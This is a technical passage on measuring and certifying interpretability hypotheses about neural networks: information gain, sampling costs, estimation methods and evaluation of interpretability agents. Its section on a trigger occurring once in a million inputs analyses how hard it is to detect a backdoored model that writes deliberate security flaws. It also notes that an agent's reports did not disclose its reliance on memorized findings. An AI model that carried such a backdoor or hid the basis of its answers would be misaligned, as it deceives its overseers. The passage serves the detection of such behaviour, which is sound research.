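Another reply is that the longer claim gets less support. John Earman made this reply in 1992, and Branden Fitelson and James Hawthorne later extended it. The weight of evidence falls from 3.17 bits for the claim about citations to 1.30 bits for the full sentence. But this depends on how one measures support. If support is the posterior probability divided by the prior, both claims score 1.8. The penalty for padding also nearly disappears when the observer already believes the added clause. If the observer gives it a probability of 99%, the full sentence has a weight of 3.06 bits.

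A stricter reply is to give no credit to any clause that a researcher could delete without changing a prediction. This works even when the clause is certain to be true, and it doesn't require a prior. But it may deny credit to a clause that matters only for experiments nobody has thought of yet. The clause about authority, for example, would matter if someone amplified the feature and asked the model how much it trusted a document.

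Subtracting an explanation's length from its score penalizes both idle clauses and lookup tables. Under *minimum description length*, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best hypothesis minimizes the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to state the data given the hypothesis. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, proposed a similar total for neural networks in 2024. Its *surprise accounting* adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the network's behavior given the explanation. The table of 15,600 outputs saves about 73,000 bits over the baseline, but storing its answers takes the same number of bits, so the net saving is zero. The induction rule saves just as much and fits in a sentence of a few hundred bits. "English text" still has a positive net saving, since it takes about 100 bits to write and saves about 1,200 over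 a million tokens. The penalty also depends on the language used to write the explanation. "Case citations" is short because English has a phrase for it, while a concept that only the model uses might take a paragraph to describe and score below a shorter, less accurate label. Lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translation program, but that constant can be far larger than the difference between two short labels.

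### Claims that seem obvious afterwards

People can also dismiss a real discovery as trivial because they already know the answer. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a large study of American soldiers and presented the opposite of several findings as if they were the real ones, such as that better-educated men had more psychological problems in the army than less-educated men. He gave a plausible reason for each before revealing that it was false, and the true findings would have sounded just as obvious.

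An observer's memory of a prior is less reliable than a record of it. Suppose someone was undecided about a hypothesis but, after a conclusive test, recalls having been 90% sure. The Bayesian surprise calculated from memory is 0.15 bits instead of 1 bit. Researchers should therefore record the prior before anyone runs the test. A prior is easier to recover from a language model than from a person, because researchers can ask the model after the test in a new conversation that leaves out the result. This doesn't work if the model's training data included the finding.

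Seeing a proposed explanation too early can also distort judgments about features. One of Kim and colleagues' three experts read the automatic explanations before looking at the text that activated each feature, and later reversed three judgments. For one feature, the expert had searched for the idea of "missing", found few matches and rejected the explanation, but on closer inspection found phrases that fit, such as "citation omitted". The other two looked at the text first and didn't make this kind of mistake, but three people are too few to show that the order was the cause.

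Lazarsfeld's trick can also serve as a test. A researcher can show observers a finding and its opposite and ask which is true. If only 60% pick the true one, the finding wasn't obvious, and an observer who gave it a 60% probability would have a Bayesian surprise of 0.74 bits on learning the answer. The opposite has to be as specific as the finding, since observers could reject a vaguer one because of its wording. For example, "disabling the previous-token head stops the copying" should be paired with "disabling the previous-token head leaves the copying intact".

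## The cost of estimating the scores

Retesting on fresh data, building contrast sets and deleting clauses one at a time all require more measurements. For an explanation with four clauses, the deletion test alone requires five scores instead of one. Whether a laboratory can afford these tests for thousands of hypotheses depends mostly on which language model makes the predictions.

### A budget for 1,000 hypotheses

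The cost of a score has up to four parts:

- *Forward passes.* The researcher runs the network on test text and records its activations. One pass gives the activations of every feature in a layer, so hypotheses about different features can share it.
- *Interventions.* The researcher changes a component and runs the network again. Hypotheses about different components need separate runs.
- *Interpreter calls.* A language model turns the hypothesis into a probability for each passage.
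- *Sampled beliefs.* Bayesian surprise requires repeated answers from a language model before and after each test.

Suppose the hypotheses concern a network with 9 billion parameters. For each hypothesis, the interpreter makes a prediction about one token in each of 3,100 passages, reading 200 tokens and writing 10 per prediction. An intervention test uses 200 prompts of 500 tokens each. The belief questions require 30 answers before the test and 30 after it, and each answer involves reading an average of 550 tokens.

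Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Both models are half price for batch jobs that can wait. To run the network itself, a laboratory could rent Nvidia's H100 chip for $2.74 an hour, the mid-October price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would process about 16,000 tokens a second, at a cost of about 5 cents per million. Writing text is slower than reading it, so the estimate for interventions is ten times higher per token.

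| Part of the cost | Amount for 1,000 hypotheses | Cost with Haiku 5.5 | Cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes, with new passages for each hypothesis | 310 million tokens | $14 | $14 |
| Interventions | 100 million tokens | $46 | $46 |
| Interpreter calls | 620 million tokens read, 31 million written | $39 | $1,550 |
| Sampled beliefs | 33 million tokens read, 0.6 million written | $2 | $72 |

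If all the hypotheses share the same passages, the forward passes cost about a cent in total. Prices for the interpreter calls vary just as widely at OpenAI. At the batch prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*, the calls would cost $81 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $3,875 with GPT-6 Astra. If Opus 5.5 wrote 300 tokens of reasoning before each probability, its calls would cost $10,850 instead of $1,550.

Chip rents are less certain than token prices. EconoTimes gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its price to $4.50 on October 1. H100 rents were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even at $4.50, the interventions would cost only about $76. The size of the network matters more, since interventions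 on one with 100 times as many parameters would cost several thousand dollars.

These figures weaken one argument for predictive surprise, that it doesn't require running the network. For features on ordinary text, running the network is the cheapest part, and predictive surprise needs the same interpreter calls as information gain. Skipping the run saves a substantial amount only for interventions on very large networks. Expected information gain can be cheaper than both. If an observer considers ten yes-or-no tests of four rival hypotheses, the interpreter makes 40 predictions instead of 3,100, and 1,000 such sets cost about $20 with Opus 5.5.

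SAGE would write four explanations for each of the 131,072 features in the dictionary, and scoring them all would cost about $20,000 with Haiku 5.5 and $810,000 with Opus 5.5.

### Telling "case citations" from "legal text"

The 3,100 passages come from a calculation of how many tokens it takes to separate two explanations. "Case citations" gains 0.025 bits per token more than "legal text", but the difference varies greatly from token to token. If all citations occur in legal text, there are six groups of tokens:

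| Token | Share of all tokens | Log score of "case citations" minus log score of "legal text" |
|---|---|---|
| Citation, feature fires | 1.35% | +2.32 |
| Citation, feature silent | 0.15% | −3.04 |
| Other legal text, feature fires | 0.45% | −4.77 |
| Other legal text, feature silent | 8.05% | +0.28 |
| Other text, feature fires | 0.20% | +1.58 |
| Other text, feature silent | 89.80% | −0.01 |

The average is 0.025 bits and the standard deviation is 0.45, which we can round up to 0.5 for safety. For the 95% margin of error to be as small as the gap, the observer needs

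n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.025)² ≈ 1,500 independent tokens

With that many tokens, an observer would still miss a real gap of 0.025 bits half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the observer must replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises n to about 3,100. Because n grows with the inverse square of the gap, separating two explanations that differ by 0.0025 bits would take about 310,000 tokens, and an observer would usually do better to call them tied.

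These numbers assume that the observer scores both explanations on the same tokens. With separate random samples, each explanation would need about three times as many tokens. Much of the variation in a log score comes from how many tokens in the sample are hard to predict, and using the same tokens for both explanations cancels part of it. For example, when the feature fires outside legal text, "case citations" loses 7.2 bits and "legal text" loses 8.8, but the difference is only 1.6 bits.

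Pairing doesn't help much in comparing explanations of different features, because the features usually fire on different tokens. If the gains of a second feature's explanation vary as much as those of "case citations", detecting a gap of 0.025 bits between the two takes about 11,000 tokens per feature. Ranking explanations across a whole dictionary therefore takes more tokens than comparing rival explanations of one feature.

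Tokens from the same passage aren't independent. A single citation covers several tokens, and a court opinion consists almost entirely of legal text. If the score differences of any two tokens in a passage have a correlation of ρ, taking m tokens from each passage multiplies the required number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 tokens per passage and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is about 6, and the observer needs about 18,400 tokens from 184 passages. This can still be cheaper than using one token per passage, because the interpreter reads each passage once and predicts every token in it. At about five written tokens per prediction, Opus 5.5 would cost $0.99 per explanation instead of $1.55, but $1.83 if the correlation were 0.10. Either way, the observer should calculate the margin of error from passage averages, because treating correlated tokens as independent would make it far too small.

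### An average inside a logarithm

Information gain is a plain average, so its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Expected information gain (EIG) has a second average inside it:

EIG = average over θ and y of [ log₂ p(y|θ) − log₂( average over θ′ of p(y|θ′) ) ]

As before, θ is the unknown and y is the test result. The inner average is the overall probability of y. For yes-or-no tests of a few rival hypotheses, both averages are short sums that need no sampling. But there are too many possibilities to list if the observer is unsure about the strength of every connection in a circuit, or if the test result is a page of text.

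The standard approach, *nested Monte Carlo*, draws N random pairs of θ and y, and for each pair draws M fresh values of θ′ to estimate the inner average. The estimate tends to be too high because it subtracts the logarithm of a noisy average, which tends to be too low. Increasing N doesn't remove this bias. For the test that is right nine times in ten, with a prior of 50%, the true EIG is 0.53 bits. The estimate averages 1.27 bits with M = 1, which is more than the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no test. It averages 0.58 bits with M = 10 and 0.54 bits with M = 100.

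Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that, with N outer samples and M inner samples for each, the mean squared error shrinks as 1/N + 1/M² for sufficiently smooth problems. When the total number of samples, T, is large, the best split makes M proportional to the square root of N. The typical error then shrinks as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for a plain average, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many samples instead of 100 times. The best split can be different when T is smaller. In one of their tests, using more inner samples than the formula recommends gave smaller errors, even with ten million samples in total.

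They also showed that the problem disappears if the test has a fixed number of possible results. The observer can estimate the probability of each result once, from the same N draws of θ, and the error shrinks at the ordinary rate. Recording results in a few categories, such as whether the copying stops, is therefore worthwhile for many hypotheses about internals, unless the categories discard differences that the rival hypotheses predict.

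For richer results, *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) replaces the inner average with a learned approximation that all N samples share. One version learns to guess θ from the result, giving a lower bound on the EIG:

EIG ≥ average of log₂ [ q(θ|y) / p(θ) ]

The shortfall is the average KL divergence between the correct beliefs after the test and the approximation q(θ|y). Another version learns the overall distribution of results, q(y), and gives an upper bound:

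EIG ≤ average of log₂ [ p(y|θ) / q(y) ]

For the 90% test, suppose the first approximation gives the indicated answer a probability of 80% when it should give 90%, and the second gives a positive result a probability of 60% when it should give 50%. The first then yields a lower bound of 0.48 bits and the second an upper bound of 0.56 bits, while the true value is 0.53 bits. The estimates converge to these biased values at a rate of T^(−1/2). A third version can remove the bias by using the learned approximation to choose better inner samples for nested Monte Carlo, but it converges at the slower nested Monte Carlo rate.

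The paper compares the methods using the same amount of computation for each. The typical bias of nested Monte Carlo was about 19 times that of the lower bound on a problem about choosing group sizes for a marketing experiment, and about 8 times that of the upper bound on a problem about learning a consumer's preferences from their choices. An older approximation did best on the marketing problem, but only because it is exact for that kind of model.

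The bias can affect a ranking of tests, because the approximation may fit some tests better than others. A lower bound favors tests whose results the approximation fits well. A researcher can safely prefer one test to another if the first test's lower bound exceeds the second's upper bound, after allowing for sampling error.

*Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) avoids nested sampling. Its bounds use signal-to-noise ratios, and are exact if the result depends linearly on the unknown quantities and all the distributions are normal. Calculating them requires knowing how much small changes in θ affect the probabilities of results. The method therefore suits a question like how much a feature must be amplified to change the output, but not a choice between two sentences about what the feature represents, because θ can't change gradually from one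 sentence to the other.

### Certifying a large number of bits

A researcher might also want to guarantee that two quantities share at least a certain amount of information, such as a circuit's activations and the page of text the model goes on to write. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that samples alone can't guarantee a large amount. Suppose a method calculates a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the bound is no higher than

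2 ln N + 5 nats

A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits of mutual information, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes the required sample size as exponential in the mutual information.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose a researcher draws N pages of text from a model and no two are the same. The model might be able to produce endlessly many different pages, or it might be picking from a pool of 70N² equally likely ones. N draws from such a pool have less than a 1% chance of a repeat. The pool's entropy is 2 ln N + 4.2 nats, so a method that has to be right in both cases can't guarantee more entropy,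 or more mutual information, than that.

Researchers can still estimate a large number of bits, but without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos trained one language model to predict a text by itself and another to predict it from a related text, then subtracted the second model's average loss from the first's. They estimated that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits and that sentences share about 55 bits with their translations. Shuffled pairs gave slightly negative values. In a simulation with a true value of 106 nats, this method gave 104, while the methods based on lower bounds gave between 5 and 62.

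Information gain is the same kind of subtraction, but it measures only how many bits better one fixed predictor does than another. The theorem doesn't limit this measurement. If every prediction gives each outcome some minimum probability, the loss on a single case has a known maximum, and the error in the average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A researcher can therefore certify that a hypothesis gains 100 bits per page over a particular baseline. This doesn't establish anything about mutual information, since a weak baseline inflates the gain.

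The limit is also irrelevant to most hypotheses about a single feature. The citation feature has an entropy of 0.141 bits per token, far below the ceiling of about 18 bits for even 50 samples. Guarantees that hold for every distribution still require many samples at this scale. The difference between "case citations" and "legal text" ranges over 7.1 bits from the worst token to the best. If an observer knows only that range, and not the standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the sample needed for a 95% margin of 0.025 bits rises from 1,500 tokens to about 150,000. An estimated standard deviation is good enough for a ranking. It could be badly wrong for a safety claim, because a sample that contains none of the worst cases will underestimate it.

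### A trigger on one input in a million

Suppose a certain phrase appears in one prompt in a million, and the model responds to it with a deliberate security flaw 90% of the time but never writes one otherwise. A hypothesis that states these probabilities gains an average of 17.6 bits on prompts with the phrase and about a millionth of a bit on each of the others. The average gain over all prompts is 0.000019 bits per prompt, and 93% of it comes from prompts with the phrase.

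A random sample of 100,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none with the phrase. On a sample without the phrase, the hypothesis scores the same as the false claim that the model never writes deliberate flaws. Even a sample of a million prompts has a 37% chance of missing the phrase. A researcher would need about 116 million prompts to measure the gain to within 10%. At 500 tokens each, running them on the 9-billion-parameter network would cost roughly $27,000 for this one hypothesis.

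The obvious remedy is to sample where the hypothesis makes a distinctive prediction, then weight the results by how common each kind of input is. This helps even with ordinary features. In the running example, an observer who knows what share of tokens belongs to each group could take 57 tokens from citations, 226 from other legal text and 158 from everything else. These 441 tokens would separate the two explanations as reliably as about 2,500 random ones.

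For the trigger, the researcher could write 500 prompts that contain the phrase and add 500 random prompts. The first 500 would give an average gain of 17.6 bits on prompts with the phrase, with a standard error of 0.3 bits. Multiplying that average by the phrase's frequency, one in a million, gives the gain per ordinary prompt. A text search is enough to find the frequency, and the runs cost about 23 cents.

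The 500 random prompts are much less informative. If none of them produces a flaw, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate on ordinary prompts is below 0.6%. That limit is thousands of times higher than the rate the hypothesis explains, so other triggers could easily exist. If one random prompt does produce a flaw, it dominates the estimate. For example, if the flaw's probability under the hypothesis were one in ten million, it alone would lower the estimated gain by 0.006 bits per prompt, about 360 times what all the prompts with the phrase contribute. Targeted sampling is therefore a good way to test whether the proposed trigger works as described, but a poor way to test whether it is the only one. Reporting the two parts separately is better than combining them in one unstable average.

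### Screening with a cheaper model

Targeted sampling makes each score cheaper, and screening reduces how many hypotheses need a careful score. Using Haiku 5.5 as the interpreter for all 1,000 hypotheses and then Opus 5.5 for the best 100 costs $39 + $155 = $194 in interpreter calls, an eighth of the cost of using Opus 5.5 for all 1,000.

Retesting catches hypotheses that scored well by chance, but a weaker interpreter's ranking can be wrong even with unlimited data. For example, an observer who recognizes only half of all case citations wrongly prefers the hypothesis "legal text", and more tokens would only make that observer more certain of it. The screen should therefore keep many more hypotheses than the researcher wants in the end.

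A researcher can look for good hypotheses among the rejected ones by computing the careful score for a random sample of them. Scoring 50 costs $78. But even if none of the 50 is good, there could still be as many as about 50 good hypotheses among the 900 rejected, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would resolve this uncertainty, but scoring it would use up the savings.

The researcher can screen some hypotheses without an interpreter. The token table already predicts the "of" feature perfectly, so they can skip every hypothesis about when that feature fires. For the citation feature, the table leaves 0.121 bits unexplained.

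Screening on random text would reject the hypothesis about the rare trigger in the first round, because its measured gain would be almost zero. Hypotheses about rare behavior need targeted inputs from the start. A share of the careful scores should also be reserved for them, with each ranked only against the others in that group.

### When ranking saves money

Ranking is worth paying for if it saves more on checking than it costs:

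K × s < (m/p₀ − m/p₁) × c

The researcher scores K hypotheses and wants to find m good ones. Scoring a hypothesis takes s units of work, and checking one takes c units. The chance that a check finds a good hypothesis is p₀ if the researcher picks at random and p₁ if the researcher picks from the top of the ranking.

Suppose that 5% of the 1,000 hypotheses are good, that 20% of those near the top of the ranking are good, and that the researcher wants 20 good ones. Picking at random takes about 400 checks and picking from the top takes 100, so the ranking saves 300. The interpreter calls cost $1,550, so the ranking pays for itself if a check costs more than $5.17. With screening, that threshold falls to $0.65. If the ranking raises the success rate only from 5% to 6%, it saves 67 checks, and the threshold is about $23 without screening and $3 with it.

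An afternoon of a researcher's time costs far more than any of these thresholds, but an automated check may cost less. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session in which Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000, which costs $0.58. If an agent could check a hypothesis in one such session, checking all 1,000 would cost $580, about a third of the cost of ranking them with Opus 5.5. Ranking them first would then waste money unless the agent's verdicts were so unreliable that a person had to redo the checks, which might happen, given HYVE's uneven results.

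The two success rates are the only terms in the formula that can't be calculated from prices. A laboratory can estimate them by checking 100 hypotheses from the top of the ranking and 100 chosen at random, without telling the checkers which are which. This test will usually reveal the difference if the true rates are 20% and 5%, but not if they are 6% and 5%. With a difference that small, the ranking is worth having only when checks are expensive.

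## Whether high-scoring hypotheses are correct and useful

Few researchers have checked whether top-ranked hypotheses are good more often than randomly chosen ones. The closest study measured whether giving observers a hypothesis improved their predictions.

### Which sample came later in training?

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a language model changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They trained the model for 25 rounds, rewarding it mainly for gaining territory. They then used 900 game transcripts to produce three kinds of hypotheses about how its behavior changed:

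- *Single features.* A different language model, Gemma 3 27B, read the transcripts, and a sparse autoencoder extracted features from its activations. Yan and colleagues kept features that became more or less active over training, and a language model described them.
- *Grouped features.* A language model discarded uninteresting features and grouped the rest by description. For example, four features about Napoleon, empire and royal titles became the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona.
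- *Summaries.* One language model summarized the transcripts in stages, and another wrote hypotheses from the summaries.

The features show how Gemma responds to the player's text. Yan and colleagues did not examine the player's own activations, so their hypotheses are about the player's behavior rather than its internals.

To test a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues took one 250-token sample from the first five rounds of training and one from the last five. Three language models guessed which sample came later, once with the hypothesis and once without it. The improvement in their accuracy is an information gain, measured in accuracy instead of bits. Yan and colleagues called a hypothesis significant if accuracy rose and the p-value was below 0.05. Three developers of the Diplomacy software also rated hypotheses without knowing their source.

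| Source of hypotheses | Significant on the prediction test | Share of ratings that were "helpful" | Share of ratings that were "interpretable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% |

The developers rated the summary hypotheses highest, but these did worst on the prediction test, perhaps partly because the samples were short. One summary hypothesis was about proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. A researcher would want to know about that, but a 250-token sample will rarely include both the proposal and the plan to attack.

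The way Yan and colleagues chose samples inflates the result for grouped features. If a hypothesis claimed that a behavior increased, they took the later sample from text where the feature fired and the earlier sample at random. Suppose imperial language appears in 5% of samples throughout training, so the hypothesis that it increases is false. The later sample would still always contain it, so a judge who believed the hypothesis would be right 97.5% of the time.

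If the language really rose from 5% to 30% of samples, the judge would again score 97.5%. With two random samples, the judge would score 50% if the rate had not changed and 62.5% if it had risen this much. The selected samples therefore test whether a judge can recognize the behavior, but not whether it became more common.

Yan and colleagues also tried random samples. The average improvement for feature hypotheses was 7.0 percentage points on random samples and 8.0 on selected samples. For summary hypotheses, it was 8.3 on both. They concluded that the two methods agree. But they don't give separate averages for grouped and single features, and the five best grouped features improved accuracy by 34 to 53 points on selected samples. The count of 26 out of 29 also comes from selected samples.

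The p-values are doubtful too. Yan and colleagues pooled the three judges' answers, but these weren't independent evidence, because the judges agreed much more when they had the hypothesis. Yan and colleagues interpret the agreement as a sign that the hypotheses carry real information, but judges who all follow the same false hypothesis would also agree. All the single-feature and summary hypotheses listed as examples in the paper have p-values above 0.05, which makes the counts of 9 and 3 hard to check.

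### Hypotheses that left people worse off

In a second study, 32 people compared early and late samples, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Seven of the 12 feature hypotheses improved accuracy, but only one of the six summary hypotheses did. The table shows the extremes.

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player increasingly divides the map into spheres of control | Features | 100% | +52 |
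| Player increasingly targets Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Player increasingly adopts an imperial persona | Features | 83% | +35 |
| Player increasingly negotiates in foreign languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
| Player has less trouble submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

The foreign-language hypothesis raised the language-model judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's accuracy. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the pairs people saw contained no foreign language. People may also have lost track of the direction of change. Their accuracy was 25% or less on all three hypotheses about a behavior that decreases with training, which would happen if they picked the sample showing the behavior.

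These results are noisy. Yan and colleagues collected 277 responses in total. If half came from questions without a hypothesis, each accuracy figure is based on about eight answers, and someone guessing would get two or fewer of eight right 14% of the time. Each reported change equals the accuracy minus 48%, the average accuracy without a hypothesis, so the changes don't account for some pairs being harder than others. The study is reasonable evidence that an interesting hypothesis can mislead people, but weak evidence about which hypotheses mislead them.

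Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses could improve play. They added ten grouped-feature hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained copy of the player, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe ten games with the hypotheses and ten without, and report a p-value of 0.006. The reported averages and spreads give that p-value with 20 games in each condition, but about 0.06 with ten. They also didn't test low-scoring hypotheses for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that higher-scoring hypotheses are more useful.

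The most practical result came from a second training run, in which the player stopped improving. One feature, which tracked whether the player correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game, distinguished the two runs from round 6, three rounds before their rewards diverged. But Yan and colleagues found this feature after they knew which run had failed, so they still need to test it as a warning sign on new runs.

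### Checking agents against published explanations

For hypotheses about circuits, researchers can compare an agent's explanations with those of human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* does this for six published analyses of circuits for tasks such as forming acronyms and remembering which object is in which box. The paper's agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, described each component, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to the experts'.

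The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component but did no better overall than a one-pass system in which Claude read a fixed set of results and wrote an explanation. Both often agreed with the experts. This comparison does not score the research process, such as testing a hypothesis on new kinds of sentences, and does not show whether a correct answer came from the experiments.

Claude had memorized at least one of the published findings. When the researchers asked about the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary, Claude listed the attention heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. It hadn't mentioned recognizing the task while analyzing it, so someone reading the agent's reports wouldn't have noticed the memorization.

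To see how much memory mattered, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled copy made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent did rely on the results. With less noise, accuracy barely changed. Claude may have remembered the answers or still seen the pattern in the data.

Claude said that it didn't recognize the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but from one example sentence it guessed the outline of a mechanism much like the published one. An agent's explanation should therefore have to improve on what the same model writes before it sees any results, so that the agent doesn't get credit for background knowledge.

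Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but on 150 ordinary text examples, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An observer who took the label to mean that the head would do this 95% of the time would have an average log score of −2.54, compared with −1.00 for an observer who always predicted 50%.

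Experts labeled 40 heads in the object-tracking circuit "value fetchers", meaning that they should attend to the correct object and copy it. Over 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so 2% of the time. Some of these heads may still help, since there are many other tokens they could attend to, but the label describes several of them poorly. A score that ranks an agent's explanation above the experts' may therefore be right.

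### Interchanging components

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a test that doesn't need expert explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. One part of a head determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what information it copies from them. The researchers swap each part separately and calculate

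distance = ½ (√JSD_attend + √JSD_copy)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the swap. It is the average KL divergence of the two sets of predictions from their midpoint.

The researchers then ask whether the heads that an agent grouped together are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. For each head, let a be the average distance to the other heads in its group and b the average distance to heads in the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

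s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. Scores range from −1 to 1. The last column shows how closely the ranking of runs by score matched their ranking by agreement with the experts' groups, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task and model | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | One-pass groups, average | Rank correlation with expert agreement |
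|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| John and Mary, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colors of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups always scored better than random ones, which suggests that the distance measures something about function. Memorizing an explanation doesn't affect the distances, because they come from the model under study. But for Pythia-160M, the score was unrelated to agreement with the experts. The test also covers only attention heads, so the researchers couldn't use it on their sixth task, whose circuit includes other components.

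A more serious limitation is that the score measures how well an agent groups heads but not whether its descriptions of them are correct. An agent could correctly group four heads that copy names, give them all the same wrong description, and still get a perfect score. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job but need their inputs in different forms, so swapping them would make them look unrelated. The test is most useful for choosing among several runs of an agent before someone checks the descriptions.

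### Mechanisms that behave alike

A score based on behavior can't distinguish two mechanisms that always behave alike, however much data it uses. Hypotheses proposing them make the same predictions and so have the same gains, as with the two hypotheses about the neuron that activates on periods.

A simple case is XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could compute it in either of these ways:

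1. (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
2. (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two mechanisms always produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps. Forcing "a AND b" to be true in the first mechanism makes the output 0 for every input. Forcing "a AND NOT b" to be true in the second makes the output 1. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the mechanisms by intervening, if they knew which activations represented these steps.

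Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that this last condition is a serious problem. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tested two candidate algorithms against every possible way of matching their steps to groups of units. In each test, they replaced the activations for one step with activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

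They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with parts of the network, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations. In similar experiments, larger networks had more explanations, while training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number.

These counts may exaggerate the disagreement, since some circuits could differ only by a connection that has little effect. The networks were also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models could behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits, so the problem doesn't seem limited to tiny networks. The results show that a perfect score on an intervention test doesn't establish that an explanation is the only one.

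### What a finite experiment can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculated how much an experiment can establish about a mechanism. Let θ be the true mechanism and θ′ any mechanism that would make the claim false. The experimenter can choose among several actions, each of which specifies an intervention and what to record. If a share w_a of the trials uses action a, the information per trial is

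D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ w_a D(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a) ]

This is the KL divergence between the results expected from the true mechanism and from the false alternative hardest to distinguish from it, using the best mix of actions. If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is wrong at most a fraction α of the time, and is sure to confirm the claim eventually, needs an average of at least

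ln(1/α) / D* trials

with D* in nats. He and colleagues illustrate the first case with two networks of four units. In one, every unit reads the other three. In the other, the units form a chain, and each copies the one before it. They chose the networks so that the output depends on the input in exactly the same way at a given delay. Inputs and outputs at that delay provide no information about which network produced them. Recording one internal unit gives 20-to-1 odds in about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds in about four.

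Even internal recordings can be identical for different mechanisms. In a larger network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depended only on the product of the two units' fidelities, which measure how reliably they compute. Fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 look the same as 0.5 and 0.64, because both pairs multiply to 0.32. Setting one of the unrecorded units directly made it possible to tell such cases apart.

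He and colleagues tested claims that a small set of attention heads in a language model carries the answer to a task. They take two prompts with different answers, run the model on the first, and replace the chosen heads' outputs with their outputs on the second. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer. A typical claim is that, for some set of at most two heads, the intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time.

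The number of interventions needed to certify a claim depends on how far the true success rate is from the threshold. If the true rate is 95%, D* is 0.0167 nats, so certifying the claim with a 5% error rate takes at least 179 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, it takes at least 5,200. Across seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each. In 89% of cases, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted.

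Simply measuring success rates on a batch of prompts was less reliable. In tests on GPT-2 models, researchers who checked each candidate set on 100 prompts would have had a 38% chance of accepting a claim that was false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, the chance would still have been 16%.

The certified circuits differed between models that behaved alike. Three models from one family all recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to carry the answer, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three, a difference that no test of accuracy could have revealed.

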